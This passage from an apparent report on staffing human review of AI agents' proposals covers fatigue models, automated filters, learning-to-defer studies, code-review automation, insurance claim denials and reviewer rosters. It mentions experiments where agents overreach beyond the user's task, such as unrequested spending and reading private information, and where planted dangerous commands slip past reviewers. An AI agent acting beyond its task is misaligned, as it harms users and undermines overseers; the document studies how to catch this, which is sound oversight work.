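The reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of proposals they can review before their reliability starts to fall. Each review after that lowers it by a fixed amount (the slope) until it reaches a minimum, r_min. With C = 25, a slope of 0.02 and r_min = 0.2, the reviewer catches every dangerous proposal among the first 25, about half of those around the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

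Suppose an agent makes 200 proposals, including 10 dangerous ones spread evenly among them. A reviewer who sees all 200 has an average reliability of 38% and catches about 3.8 of the dangerous ones. If an automated filter instead lets 160 proposals run and sends the reviewer 40, including 8 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer's average reliability is 94% and they catch about 7.5. The filter lets two dangerous proposals through, but that is far fewer than the 6.2 or so that the reviewer missed because of fatigue when reviewing all 200.

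The same formula gives results for some other arrangements:

| What people review | Dangerous proposals among them | Caught | Not caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 10 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| The filter's 40 | 8 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 40 chosen at random | 2 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| All 200, with the filter's 40 first | 10 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| All 200, split among five people | 10 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Sending fewer proposals helps only if the filter can pick out the dangerous ones. Sending 40 at random gives the worst result in the table. If the proposals can wait in a queue, as flagged posts often can, putting the suspicious ones first works slightly better than dropping the rest. However, the reviewer has to read 160 more proposals to catch half a fault more. A coding agent's prompts are hard to sort this way because the agent usually needs an answer before it can continue. The best result would come from either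 five reviewers or one reviewer whose breaks fully restored their capacity.

The model also gives a rule for deciding whether to send a single proposal. After the first 25, each extra review lowers the reviewer's chance of catching each later dangerous proposal by two percentage points, until that chance reaches its minimum. If four dangerous proposals are still to come before then, one extra review means the reviewer will catch 0.08 fewer of them on average. If the reviewer still catches 90% of dangerous proposals, the extra proposal is worth sending only if it has at least a 9% chance of being dangerous.

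### Turan's own results

Turan tested the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and Turan varied the score above which an action is escalated, meaning sent to a person.

With a reviewer who never errs, the cheapest policy was to escalate almost everything, because Turan counted letting through an action from the "block" group as 50 times as costly as an unnecessary prompt. With a reviewer who tires, the safest policy was to escalate about two thirds:

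| Capacity (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve without measuring it in any person, and says so in the paper. With a curve this steep and a reasonably good filter, sending less than everything will almost inevitably come out best. The exact percentages mean little for an ordinary team, because two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, whereas hardly any are in daily use. The order of the actions also matters. If the dangerous ones had been evenly spread, the formula would let through about 51% at full escalation with C = 25, instead of 57%.

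A filter also needs a definition of "dangerous", so a company that buys one is adopting somebody's tolerance for risk. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. Real people might disagree more or less than this.

### When does sending fewer proposals backfire?

In the example with 200 proposals, the 40 that the filter sends to the reviewer must include at least 4 of the 10 dangerous ones to match the result of sending everything. That is only twice what random choice would achieve on average, but a filter could fall short on an unfamiliar kind of task. The reviewer would not be able to tell, because they never see the proposals that the filter lets through without review.

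The filter's advantage also disappears if the reviewer's reliability doesn't decline much. If it never falls below 70%, sending everything and sending the filter's 40 both catch about 7.5 of the 10 dangerous proposals. If it never falls below 80%, sending everything catches 8.3 and sending the filter's 40 catches only 7.6. The Norwegian radiologists' detection rate was still about 86% at the 150th mammogram in a session. A reviewer that steady would catch roughly 8.7 if they saw everything and 7.1 if they saw the filter's 40.

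Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, but Anthropic's testers blocked 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% after 50 prompts. At those rates, a reviewer would catch 0.8 of the 10 dangerous proposals when sent everything and 1.4 when sent only the 40 that the filter flagged. If the filter blocked all 40 itself, it would stop 8 dangerous proposals without a reviewer, and a person would mainly be needed to approve the 32 harmless ones. This is a realistic option where an automated check is good, and Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the planted commands.

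Some faults get past both the filter and the person. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine to a person and would look just as routine to a language model that saw only that line. If the filter and the reviewer see the same limited information, they will tend to miss the same faults, and changing the number of prompts won't fix that. Testing the filter against people's past decisions wouldn't reveal the problem either, since people approved those faults too. Showing the reviewer more information might help, and so might running the agent where it can't do much damage.

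### Systems that learn when to ask

Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem called learning to defer, in which a system learns which cases to leave to an AI and which to send to a person. Most of this research assumes that the person is equally good all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and presents FALCON, a system that chooses based on both the case and how many cases the person has already handled. It might send a hard case to a fresh reviewer but leave an equally hard one to the AI after the reviewer has handled many.

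The simulated reviewers' accuracy rises over the first few cases and then declines along an S-shaped curve. One starts at 90%, reaches 100%, and later falls towards 70%. During training, FALCON receives a reward for every correct decision, whoever makes it, and a penalty if it sends the person more or less than an agreed share of the cases.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four older methods on sorting pictures into 100 categories. The scores below are percentage accuracies, averaged over every possible division of work between the AI and the person. Each method was tested on the same fatigue pattern it was trained on.

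| Simulated reviewer | FALCON | Best older method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 79.6 | 78.8 | 0.8 |
| Declines gradually | 76.9 | 73.1 | 3.8 |
| Falls from over 90% to under 50% within 80 cases | 72.4 | 67.4 | 5.0 |

Tracking fatigue helped mainly when the reviewer tired a lot. With methods trained on a broad mix of fatigue patterns, the gains were 2.5, 4.6 and 4.2 points, so FALCON had some advantage even with the steady reviewer. But Zhang and colleagues note that with a steady reviewer, dividing the work between the person and the AI was no longer better than leaving it all to one of them.

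These tests used no human reviewers. The part the paper calls a real-world study simulates decisions about images of colon tissue. It uses a published fatigue curve for mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. That decline is much steeper than the one in Norway's screening records. FALCON also treats every case as equally tiring and does not model recovery during a session. It counts all errors as equally bad, which would be a poor way to score the review of dangerous commands.

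Even reviewers who don't get tired have time for only so many cases a day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a system that divides cases among a team. It estimates how likely each person, and the AI, is to be right about each case. A solver then looks for the assignment with the most expected correct decisions that keeps everyone within their daily quota.

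DeCCaF was tested on possible fraud in bank account applications, with nine simulated analysts and six scenarios that varied alert volume and error costs. On average, it reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4%. It clearly beat the main rival method in five scenarios, but in the sixth it was not clearly better than assigning cases at random. Because the simulated analysts are as good on their last case as on their first, DeCCaF can help a manager decide who should review which cases, but not how large the quota should be.

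Alves and colleagues also point out that if the system gives the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate will rise and may look worse than a weaker colleague's. They suggest regularly giving everyone some randomly chosen cases so that managers can compare people fairly.

### Low-risk code changes at Meta

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a filter in everyday use at Meta that approves some code changes without human review. Over the previous year, the changes that people submitted had doubled in length and each developer had submitted 51% more of them, while the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

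At Meta, an AI-written change normally has to pass three checks to avoid being sent to a person. First, fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by financial-reporting law, and changes from AI tools that the company hasn't vetted. A statistical model then ranks the change by how likely it is to cause trouble, and only the safest 20% pass, or the safest 50% if they come from a task with a good record. Last, a language model reads the code and must rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher, with no sign of risk. Changes that pass all three checks still wait for a while so that someone can object. For human-written code, only the safest 5% are considered by default.

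By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into effect. These changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often as other changes, and developers reversed them a third as often.

Those ratios don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because Meta selected the changes for being low-risk. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at about 13 times the rate of the rest, whoever reviewed them. The ratios also include any changes that RADAR reviewed but that never took effect, which couldn't cause an incident.

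Meta could measure RADAR's effect by sending a random sample of the eligible changes to human reviewers anyway. Adams and colleagues don't report whether people now review the riskier changes more carefully, which is the benefit Turan's model predicts. A loosely worded footnote seems to mean that experts examined the incidents and judged that a human reviewer would have missed all of them too.

### Do people take more care when they see fewer prompts?

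In Yan's experiment with the 18-action day, 44 participants had help from an almost ideal filter, a model that allowed 8 necessary actions and sent them the other 10, including all 7 that went beyond the task. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% for the people who decided on all 18 actions. The gap is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that removing harmless prompts made people more careful with the rest. This is consistent with Turan's model, since a reviewer with a capacity of 25 wouldn't tire over 18 prompts, and it suggests that a filter won't improve decisions much for people who aren't yet tired.

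Another 35 participants wrote standing rules before the day began. They chose whether the agent could always act, had to ask or could never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But these participants blocked only 97 of 245 overreaching actions (39.6%), about 20 percentage points fewer than the people who decided on everything. They didn't reliably save time either, once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules.

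Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left those decisions for later. When the agent did ask, they approved 66.8% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% among people who decided on every action and 46.1% among those who had the model's help. People with rules may have felt already protected by them, though the data can't show this. Yan assigned some of the later recruits only to the rules group, so the comparison wasn't fully randomized.

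Choosing "ask" was often sensible. A rule against all spending would have blocked both the airport ride the user wanted and the lounge pass they hadn't requested. Private information was the only category in which every action was overreach, and 10 of the 16 "never" rules covered it. Narrower rules, such as allowing rides up to a set price, might let people decide more cases in advance.

### Showing what an action would do

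A prompt can also make each decision better. Hossain and colleagues tested two more versions, between the short description and the fullest prompt, with 20 people on each of the four versions. The table adds discrimination (d′), calculated from their refusal rates, and the most decisions a person could make in an hour at the median speed.

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | Median time | Most decisions per hour |
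|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16.3 s | 221 |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 23.4 s | 154 |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 38.6 s | 93 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33.2 s | 108 |

More information made people more willing to refuse requests, but also better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. Most of the improvement came from the added facts, though stating the consequence outright may have helped further. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower than with the plain log (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher).

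Participants rated the two fullest prompts as much more demanding than the short one (about 44 versus 27 on a 100-point scale). Nobody has tested whether people would still read them after a hundred decisions. The consequence statement also depends on a program that tracks what the agent has done, and that program missed 13 of 120 violations in a separate test.

### The time budget

The workload that a team gives a reviewer has to satisfy a simple limit:

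items per hour × seconds per item ≤ 3,600

If the left side is larger, even an alert reviewer must either let the queue grow or spend less time on each item than planned. The limits on lines of code per hour express the same budget in another unit. A sensible plan also leaves spare time, since proposals arrive unevenly and some take far longer than the median.

The times from Hossain and colleagues show how a filter and a fuller prompt can work together. The earlier example had 200 proposals, 10 of them dangerous. Ignoring fatigue, a reviewer who checks all 200 with short prompts spends 54 minutes and catches 4.5 of the dangerous ones. If the reviewer instead checks only the 40 that the filter passes on, using the fullest prompt, the review takes 22 minutes and the reviewer catches about 6.1 of the 8 dangerous ones among them.

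Without a filter, the consequence prompt could make things worse by slowing reviewers down. In one hour, a reviewer could get through 221 proposals with short prompts, but only 108 with the consequence prompt. If 5% of proposals were dangerous and everything unreviewed ran automatically, the reviewer would catch about 5 dangerous proposals with short prompts and about 4 with the consequence prompt. These figures are rough, since people would probably refuse fewer proposals when danger is rare.

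A team can therefore set the number of proposals by dividing a reviewer's daily time by the time a careful decision takes. With two hours a day and 33 seconds per decision, one person can review at most 217 proposals a day, and the filter should send them the riskiest ones up to that number. If more than 217 are too dangerous to run without review, the team needs more reviewers or an agent with less power.

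### Cigna's batches of denials

A required human review can take very little time. One example is PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on in March 2023. The software compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna doesn't consider medically necessary. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

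According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used the system to deny over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. By these accounts, the process never required the doctors to look at the files, so rest could not have fixed the problem.

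Cigna (2023) replied that the reports had misrepresented PxDx, which it called a way to pay doctors faster. In a fuller statement, Cigna said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, applies only after treatment, and pays 94% of the claims automatically. The company described it as simple sorting that involves no algorithms or AI. It said that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but didn't say how long they spend on them.

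If the 94% also applies to those two months, the software handled about five million claims and left 6% for the doctors. A filter can remove nearly all the cases and still leave reviewers with far more than they have time to read.

Some of those denials were wrong. Cigna refused to pay for one patient's $350 vitamin D test, and its doctors upheld the refusal on appeal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Few mistakes would be found this way, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

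State insurance commissioners and federal lawmakers raised concerns after the report, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. Patients also sued, and in 2025 a federal judge in California let their claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty go forward, partly because Cigna's own rules called for a doctor to evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the patients to amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). The ruling did not decide whether the reviews were adequate.

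The docket published by Georgetown Law lists an order of dismissal on 13 August 2026. That order doesn't seem to have ended the whole case, because a later filing, *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp 2026.08.24 JOINT STIPULATION* (2026), describes document searches as still under way. It also mentions a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

A former executive who helped create PxDx told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would have meant hiring many more medical directors. Even one minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours, or about 15 doctors working full time for two months. In those two months, one doctor could have given a minute each to about 20,000 claims, a sixth of the number the busiest doctor signed.

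## How should reviewers' sessions, breaks and rotation be arranged?

Besides knowing how many proposals its reviewers can handle, a team has to decide how long each person should work before stopping. Airport security and cervical screening have had official limits for years, but regulators set them with little evidence about when people start to miss things. Later tests at airports suggest that sessions somewhat longer than the limit do little harm unless the work arrives fast.

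### What the existing rules require

Under point 4.1.2.11 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who check cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least 10 minutes away from them. The rule applies only while images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. Screeners don't have to rest during the 10 minutes, and many search bags by hand or help passengers. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) report in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that the 20-minute figure did not come from research on baggage. An airport security expert told them it probably came from laboratory studies of vigilance.

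American rules on cervical screening limit the number of slides a person examines. In a history of the limit, Birdsong (2012) describes a 1987 newspaper article about women harmed by smear tests that had missed their disease. Some of the laboratories involved had people examining 200 or more slides a day. Congress passed a law in 1988, and since 1993 the regulations have allowed each person at most 100 slides in 24 hours. Birdsong notes that the number had no robust data behind it, "but clearly a limit was needed". Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, attributes the number to expert opinion.

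Screeners who examine the maximum of 100 slides must spread them over at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. According to the rule's text on omb.report, the maximum falls in proportion for anyone who examines slides for less than eight hours, so four hours would allow 50. Laboratories must also set a limit for each screener based on their performance. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, warns laboratories never to treat the maximum as a productivity target.

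New York currently has a stricter limit of 80 gynaecological slides a day, or up to 96 for experienced screeners with a good record, according to the State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026). The document also contains a proposal from August 2026 to raise the general limit to 100. Slides examined at a second job count towards the limit, and laboratories must reassess each screener at least every six months. CAP Today, a pathology magazine, lists a recommendation that screeners average no more than 70 slides a day, with half an hour of breaks in a four-hour shift. Limits of 70, 80 and 100 for much the same work suggest that nobody knows exactly where errors begin to rise.

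According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, British guidance from 2003 required breaks in cervical screening every 10 to 15 minutes. At the American pace, screeners would stop after every two or three slides, so the figure may instead refer to how long the breaks should last.

A single limit is harder to justify in air traffic control. Terenzi, Ricciardi and Di Nocera (2022), in *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, cite some studies of supervisory work in which performance declined after 20 to 30 minutes and others in which it took two hours to decline. They conclude that airspace, time of day and local requirements vary too much for one standard on the length and frequency of breaks.

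Breaks also can't make up for a badly planned shift. Terenzi and colleagues describe 13 air traffic controllers who felt most tired on night shifts, even though they handled fewer aircraft. They also cite a review estimating that 12-hour shifts double the risk of incidents compared with 8-hour ones. A team that reviews AI proposals around the clock should therefore plan its shifts before it sets session lengths.

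Content moderators can have a minimum daily reviewing time instead of a maximum. Accenture required some teams to review for at least 6.3 hours a day. A limit on exposure to distressing material could protect moderators' health, but it would be a poor guide to how long other reviewers can work accurately.

### Counting work that a machine has already checked

The American slide limit also covers slides that a machine has examined first, which makes it a useful model for limiting the workload of people who check AI output. The machine picks out the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. A person looks at those areas and, if anything seems wrong, examines the whole slide. Laboratories used to count these slides in different ways. In 2010 the FDA told them to count a look at the selected areas as half a slide, a full examination as one, and both as one and a half.

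The number of slides a person can examine in a day then depends on how many need the second step:

| Slides that need a full examination after the first look | Average count per slide | Most slides in a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 200 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 142 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 100 |
| All | 1.5 | 66 |

So the machine raises the daily limit only if fewer than half of the slides need a full examination. A team could weight AI proposals similarly, with a low weight for those that reviewers can decide from a summary and a higher one for those that require opening the agent's log. The team should base the weights on measured review times, because a log may take ten times as long to read as a summary.

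Gutierrez compared the FDA's weights with times from 102 screeners. The median time for a full examination was close to the assumed 4.8 minutes, but the median is enough time for only half the slides. The limit might have to be lower than 100 to give people enough time for three quarters of them. He proposed giving each screener personal weights, updated from their work over the previous few weeks.

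Personal weights would suit people who work at different speeds, but if a screener begins to skim, each slide takes less time and gets a lower weight, so the screener can take on even more slides. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a fixed range, which would limit this problem but not remove it. A team that sets quotas from its reviewers' recent speed would also need to check their accuracy.

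### What happened when baggage screeners worked for longer

Airports can measure how well screeners detect threats during ordinary work because their software adds images of weapons and other dangerous items to some X-rays of real bags. The software records whether the screener spots each one and immediately shows them the result.

Buser and colleagues used these records in a four-month trial at an international airport. They randomly assigned screeners to two groups and analysed the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. One group could review images for up to an hour and stop earlier if they felt tired, while the other stopped after about 20 minutes. Both groups worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint.

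| | Up to 60 minutes (22 people) | About 20 minutes (19 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Planted threats detected | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a hand search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

The groups performed about equally well, but with so few screeners, the true detection rates could still differ by more than four percentage points in either direction. The trial also provides little evidence about working for a full hour, because sessions in the longer group averaged only 35 minutes. Screeners gave a reason for stopping early in 436 of that group's 1,170 sessions, but only 129 of those ended because the screener wanted to stop.

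Within the longer sessions, detection declined only when images arrived quickly, which about 15% of them did. The 15 screeners who answered a survey at the end said that, on average, it became hard to continue after 39 minutes and the ideal length was 32 minutes. Buser and colleagues recommend considering sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if other airports get similar results.

In an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, summarised by Buser and colleagues, the detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30 when screeners viewed more than 5.4 images a minute. The share of threats missed therefore more than doubled, from 6% to 13%. Detection stayed stable at a slower pace.

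Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 planted threats shown to 1,482 screeners over two years, which was enough data to detect much smaller changes. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and detection declined even within them. If the images were spread evenly over 20 minutes, the estimates imply a drop of about one percentage point at an average workload and 1.4 points at a high one.

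Where screeners worked had an effect of similar size. They detected 1.1 percentage points more of the threats in a quiet room than at the checkpoint, with its noise and impatient passengers. Their detection declined just as much during a session in either place.

The differences between individuals were much larger. Latscha and colleagues estimate that a screener one standard deviation below the average would detect about 80% of planted threats, and a screener one standard deviation above it about 92%. Choosing and training reviewers well would probably improve detection more than shortening a 20-minute session.

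Results from baggage screening may still be too optimistic for AI review. The planted threats make targets more common, and screeners learn from immediate feedback when their attention has slipped. Someone who approves an agent's commands usually has neither advantage. This is a reason to start with sessions nearer 30 minutes than 60, even though the airport trial found no clear harm from the longer ones.

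### Do breaks help people catch more?

Breaks make people feel better more reliably than they improve detection. In a laboratory experiment that Buser and colleagues published in 2020, professional screeners worked for 60 minutes, either continuously or with a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes. Those who worked continuously reported more distress, but breaks made no difference to performance. In both groups, false alarms declined after the first 20 minutes, and screeners made decisions faster over time.

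In 2019, Chavaillaz and colleagues gave novices either a 10-minute break every 20 minutes, a 5-minute break every 20 minutes, or breaks whenever they wanted them. Performance over the hour was about the same in all three groups, and the researchers concluded that airports could let screeners choose their own breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite other laboratory experiments in which breaks reduced the decline in performance, whether or not people chose them, but note that not every study has found this.

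One explanation is that breaks can only restore performance that has declined, as it had for Mackworth's observers. If baggage screeners' performance hardly declines in an hour, a break can restore little, and a small experiment will probably find no benefit.

*Take a break* (Partridge, Taib and colleagues, 2023) found a similar result in radiology over a longer session. Forty-five mammogram readers examined 40 cases of tomosynthesis, the slower form of mammography, in just under two hours on average. Twenty-one readers had breaks, generally every 40 minutes and for a median of 7.6 minutes, and the other 24 had none.

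Readers without breaks reported more fatigue than readers with breaks (44 against 33 on a 0 to 100 scale). Their blinks also grew longer during the session, which didn't happen in the group with breaks. But overall accuracy was 87% in both groups.

Breaks may have helped readers detect cancers. Among readers without breaks, the median detection rate fell from 100% in the first 20 cases to 90% in the last 20, while it stayed at 92.3% among those with breaks. The set contained only 19 cancers, so a 10-point fall amounts to about one more missed cancer per reader, which could easily be due to chance.

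In the study by Partridge and colleagues, readers at three hospitals took breaks and readers at the other three worked straight through. Because readers were not assigned to the groups at random, differences between the hospitals could have hidden an effect of breaks or created a false one. One reader at the hospitals without breaks needed to stop after 40 minutes and was moved to the group with breaks, which removed a struggling reader from the no-break group.

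Less fatigue is a good enough reason to offer breaks, since people have to do this work every day.

### What breaks and rotation cost

People need time to get back into the work after a break. The mammography records from England allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a reader examines 200 mammograms and takes a break halfway. If the break fully returned them to how they read at the start of a session, they would spend about ten minutes longer on the second hundred than if they had continued, and they would recall about 0.6 more women, nearly all of them healthy. This assumes that reading times and recall rates change steadily between the points that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report.

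The actual loss from a short break is probably smaller, because the break only partly resets how people read. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting breast screening experts choose their own breaks and read up to 200 women's mammograms in a row, with as few interruptions as possible.

A break that made reviewers slower and more suspicious could help when they are approving an agent's commands. Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through, so the added caution would be worth a few extra rejections. Nobody seems to have tested whether breaks have this effect on command approval.

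Rotation has another drawback when the next reviewer doesn't know the background to a decision. Terenzi and colleagues mention that people in several kinds of work consider handovers risky. A baggage screener can hand over easily because each bag is a separate case. But a reviewer may need to know what an agent did in its first thirty-nine requests to understand the fortieth. In Hossain and colleagues' example, an agent sends out a file that it built from private data. The new reviewer needs either a record of the earlier steps or enough time to read the log.

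This suggests rotating reviewers between tasks rather than during them. A reviewer who has followed an agent through most of a task should normally finish it, even if the session runs ten minutes over. If tasks last for hours, the team can agree in advance on points where the agent stops and summarises its work for the next reviewer.

### Sharing the work between people

A team can also protect its reviewers by spreading proposals more evenly among them. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports randomised trials at Meta of two ways to do this.

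In the first trial, which involved about 28,000 code authors, the software that suggests reviewers began to favour people with less work. Authors chose these people when they had reasonable expertise, which shifted the load. Otherwise, authors looked further down the list for someone more experienced. Review time did not change significantly.

Authors had good reason to choose reviewers carefully, since reviewers who know a file well seem more likely to catch its security defects. Other companies have also had mixed results with software that considers reviewers' workloads. Rigby and colleagues report that reviews at Microsoft became 14% to 21% faster when the company's software took each person's open reviews into account. Ericsson examined 47 changes by hand, concluded that a similar system reduced neither workload nor waiting time, and abandoned it.

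Meta's second trial covered changes sent to a whole team, where everyone could assume that somebody else would look. The software assigned each review to one of the three most suitable people, chosen at random. This cut the time in review by 11.6%, with no sign that people rushed. The trial shows that a team can make one person responsible for each proposal without slowing the work, but it measured speed, so it doesn't show whether a named reviewer catches more faults.

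Here is how the main arrangements compare:

| Arrangement | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed breaks | Less distress than no breaks, but no better detection in the baggage experiments | Interrupt people who are working well |
| Self-chosen breaks | Detection held up well in English mammography, and in baggage screening at moderate workloads | People with a queue to clear may not stop |
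| Alternating tasks | Common at airports, but the baggage trials don't separate it from rest | Lost context |
| Two reviewers in opposite orders | No extra cancers found in the trial of over a million women | Takes twice the work of a single review |
| One named reviewer, chosen partly by workload | Naming a reviewer shortened reviews at Meta, while balancing workloads had mixed results | The person with time may not know the subject |

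Self-chosen breaks within a maximum session length look like the best default. The maximum protects people who would otherwise keep going because of a queue, and the freedom to stop earlier allows for the large differences between individuals. This works only if stopping has no penalty. A reviewer whose manager counts completed proposals will tend to carry on when tired, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping targets that discourage careful checking. They also suggest rotating people between AI-assisted and unaided versions of the same task to help preserve their skills, but they have not tested this.

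In the trial of opposite reading orders, two readers examined every woman's mammograms, whichever order they used, so the result isn't evidence against having a second reviewer. For AI proposals, a second reviewer makes most sense when a mistake would be very serious. That person should decide before seeing the first reviewer's answer.

### What does the EU AI Act require?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 covers how companies design these systems. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act as requiring that people be able to watch for anomalies, guard against relying too much on the system, interpret its outputs, and override or reverse them. For certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately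 confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

Neither article sets a maximum number of decisions, a session length or a schedule of breaks. A regulator might still decide that a reviewer with two seconds per case can't interpret the system's output or lacks the necessary support. But a team can't work out a roster from the Act the way a laboratory can from the slide limit.

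Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 in areas such as hiring and credit scoring. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for those areas and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations should check the current consolidated text before relying on these dates. Ordinary coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk category, so the duties wouldn't usually cover approving their commands.

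### A sample roster

Suppose a company's agents work from 9:00 to 17:00, and a filter sends 1,200 of their proposed actions to people each day. The company wants a second person to check the 60 riskiest, which brings the total to 1,260 reviews. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 33 to 39 seconds to decide when they saw the fuller prompts, so the company allows 40 seconds per review, or 14 hours of reviewing a day.

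Each session lasts 30 minutes, but the plan fills only 24 of them. The rest is for proposals that take longer than expected and for sudden increases in the queue. A session therefore holds 36 reviews, and the team needs 35 sessions a day. If each person does five, or two and a half hours in total, seven people can cover the work:

| Reviewer | Sessions begin at |
|---|---|
| A | 9:00, 10:30, 12:00, 14:00, 15:30 |
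| B | 9:00, 10:30, 12:30, 14:00, 15:30 |
| C | 9:30, 11:00, 12:30, 14:00, 16:00 |
| D | 9:30, 11:00, 13:00, 14:30, 16:00 |
| E | 10:00, 11:30, 13:00, 14:30, 16:00 |
| F | 10:00, 11:30, 13:30, 15:00, 16:30 |
| G | 10:00, 12:00, 13:30, 15:00, 16:30 |

At least two people are on duty all day, so somebody is always available for a second check. Three are on duty during the periods that start at 10:00, 14:00 and 16:00, and the company would move these periods to match its busy times. Everyone has at least an hour between sessions for other work or rest, including a free hour around lunchtime.

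The software gives each proposal to one named reviewer, normally whoever on duty has the shorter queue, but it keeps requests from the same agent job with the same reviewer where possible. Reviewers can stop early, and an off-duty colleague takes over. If the queue grows, the team also calls in that colleague instead of asking the people on duty to speed up.

In the next table, "field evidence" means evidence from real work in other jobs, since nobody has tested a roster like this with people who review AI proposals.

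| Choice | Support |
|---|---|
| Sessions of at most 30 minutes | Field evidence from baggage screening, at a moderate pace |
| Freedom to stop early | Field evidence that people can work well this way, but not that it improves detection |
| At least an hour between sessions | Judgement alone |
| 40 seconds per review | Laboratory evidence on how long people take, but not on whether they keep it up |
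| Extra help when the queue grows | Field evidence that detection declines more at a fast pace |
| Six spare minutes per session | Judgement alone |
| Two and a half hours of reviewing a day | Judgement alone |
| One named reviewer per proposal | Field evidence for faster reviews, none for better detection |
| Keeping one job with one reviewer | Judgement, with some support from code review |
| A second check of the 60 riskiest proposals | Judgement alone |
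| A quiet place to work | Field evidence from baggage screening |

The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on how long each decision takes. If a careful review takes 60 seconds instead of 40, the team needs 53 sessions and 11 people. With only seven people, each would have to do seven or eight sessions a day and would lose the hour between sessions. The company would do better to give the agents less power or improve the filter than to fit the extra reviews into the same roster.

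The roster wouldn't suit code changes, because a reviewer may need most of a 30-minute session to understand what a change is for. Code changes should go to someone who knows the files, in a longer block that the reviewer can end when they choose. On a team with both kinds of work, people could review code between their sessions on the queue, but that would leave them much less rest from reviewing. Writing code or answering colleagues' questions would be more of a break.

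## How can an organisation tell that its reviewers are slipping?

Several choices in a roster like this are guesses, so the company has to check whether its reviewers still catch faults late in a session. The most direct way is to put known faults into the queue and count how many the reviewers reject. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for more than twenty years.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

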